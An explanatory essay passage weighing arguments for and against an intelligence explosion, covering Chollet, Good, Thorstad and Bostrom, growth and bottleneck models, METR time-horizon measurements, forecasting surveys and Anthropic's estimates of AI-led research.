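The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that most of what people call their intelligence is outside their heads, in language, books and tools. No individual human has ever designed a mind better than their own. Instead, civilisation as a whole improves itself, and according to Chollet its progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. On this view, a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person would be one more contributor to that progress and wouldn't suddenly outrun it.

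Chollet is right that the steep part of the human curve doesn't reflect a rise in individual intelligence, so it is poor evidence for what a rise in machine intelligence would do. However, culture may give machines an advantage. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so they start with the kind of knowledge that Burke and Wills lacked, such as recipes. Henrich also argues that larger and better-connected groups accumulate knowledge faster, and developers can run many thousands of copies of an AI that share their findings within seconds. If humans succeeded because of how many minds they had and how well those minds were connected, AI could have a very large effect without any single system being much more intelligent than a person.

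Copies of an AI program can exchange text, but they can't learn from experiments that nobody has done. Running more copies also wouldn't speed up every experiment, since a new variety of wheat, for example, takes a season to grow.

A modest change in the brain may have allowed humans to accumulate culture, which then produced the rest of the difference between us and chimpanzees. If so, the change had a huge effect because it crossed a threshold. There may be another threshold above us, where a mind can do something that humans can't even begin to do, but one crossing in the past is no evidence of a second. Or accumulating culture may already be the most important ability of this kind, and greater intelligence would only speed it up.

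### Can improvement keep feeding on itself?

Forecasts of superintelligence often rely on feedback. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine would then design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't rely on a comparison between humans and other apes, but it does assume that the improvement continues.

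Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, focuses on how much growth superintelligence would require. Some supporters expect machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and Chalmers considers the possibility of a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI may approach human intelligence and that intelligence can be measured by a single number. Even so, growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, and doubling every two years would take twenty. In Bostrom's much faster model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

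Thorstad recalls a similar projection of human population. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the growth of AI to slow as well. One is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry made up for it with more people and money.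 Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would have the same trouble as human researchers, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

Suppose an AI's first redesign makes it 10 per cent more capable. If every later redesign also adds 10 per cent, then after a hundred redesigns it will be nearly 14,000 times as capable as it was at the start. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), it will never be three times as capable. We can't tell from human evolution which of these is closer to the truth for machines.

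Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If a program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that can be made faster and one-tenth on steps that can't, it can never run more than ten times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

Here s is how many times faster the improvable steps become. With s = 10, the whole program runs 5.3 times as fast, and with s = 1,000, only 9.9 times as fast. Factories, mines and power stations could slow hardware improvement in the same way. A commenter on the 2011 post suggested a bottleneck in mathematics. Laying out a circuit and managing a computer's memory both involve problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most experts think there isn't one. He granted that practical cases may be much easier than the worst ones.

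Thorstad's last reason is that performance rises far more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, computing power grew exponentially while the usual measures of performance rose linearly. This argument is weaker than it looks, because growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. In chess ratings, each extra 400 points multiplies the expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so if a program gains 400 points a decade, its expected ratio against the same opponent grows exponentially.

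Thorstad also responds to an opposing argument from Chalmers, who suggests that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that plenty of people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have designed a computer, so the example shows the effect of design skill rather than intelligence. This is a fair reply to a claim about intelligence, but a weaker one to forecasters whose argument requires only machines that are good at designing machines.

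Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of further improvement

If effort and difficulty both double, AI keeps improving at the same rate. An explosion requires effort to grow faster than difficulty for a long time. Bostrom gives examples of how difficulty might be low for a while. The first computer simulation of a human brain could probably run faster after some simplification, and an AI that had read a small library could read a bigger one. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible, but they are the easy improvements that any new technology offers. Bostrom himself expects improvements to brain simulation to give diminishing returns before long.

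Thorstad makes a strong case against treating an intelligence explosion as the natural result of machines that can improve themselves. His case doesn't show that growth will stop near the human level, because his reasons apply to growth over many orders of magnitude and are compatible with several large steps beyond us. He grants that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know.

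In a 2010 review quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Models now exist, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) partly supports Thorstad. It finds that growth toward infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. Much depends on how long each AI takes to help build a better one.

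Suppose each trip around the loop takes a month, and the trips multiply ability by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. After a year, ability has grown by a factor of about six billion. That is much faster than exponential growth, but ability will still be finite on every later date. To reach infinity by some date, the trips must get shorter without limit, for example by taking a month, then half a month, then a quarter, so that infinitely many fit into two months. Training runs and chip factories take time, which makes that very unlikely but doesn't rule out growth by a factor of six billion.

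### Forecasts without the human precedent

Many recent forecasts don't mention evolution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. This forecast depends on how much research AI can do, which people can measure.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reviews the methods forecasters now use, including expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. Forecasts from markets and computing models mostly place human-level AI in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every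 task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

These methods avoid the problems of arguing from apes but have others. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters can check hardly any past forecasts of this kind, because the predicted events haven't happened yet. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, and rephrasing a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Standard tests also go out of date quickly, because the best systems often reach the top scores within two years, sometimes after seeing the questions in training.

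The research organisation METR measures AI systems on a scale with no fixed top score. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate how long a task can be before an AI system's chance of completing it falls to 50 per cent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this "time horizon" at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026.

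Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is the best candidate so far, but it is narrow. A system that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. In June, it described its result for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

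The projection depends heavily on the period chosen. In METR's January figures, the time horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic, which makes Claude, put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026). Getting from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Systems would reach a working year in |
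|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 |
| 4 months | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | late 2029 |

All three dates depend on the trend continuing, and the population forecasters made the same assumption about their trend in 1960. Growth so far has relied on rapidly rising spending on chips and electricity, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. But the doubling time could shorten if AI systems start to do much of the research.

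Anthropic has published figures relevant to that last possibility. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

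These two findings are consistent. If Claude's 26 per cent of the work had taken no time, the other 74 per cent would still have taken as long as before, so the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. Sarma and colleagues also suggest a half as the point at which people who expect slow progress should reconsider. The calculation is too simple, because it assumes that tasks are done one after another, but it shows how AI could take over a large part of research before the overall pace changed much.

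There is little independent evidence on the quality of such work. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't show how good AI research is in general, but they suggest that writing the code is easier for these systems than deciding what the results mean.

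Forecasters who use such measurements can test machines directly, so they no longer need evolution to show that machines can do intellectual work. But the measurements still depend on humans, because a time horizon is expressed in hours of skilled human work. A system with a one-year horizon might be no better than a competent engineer given a year. A task that no person could ever finish has no length in human hours, so METR's trend can't be extended to tasks beyond every human's ability.
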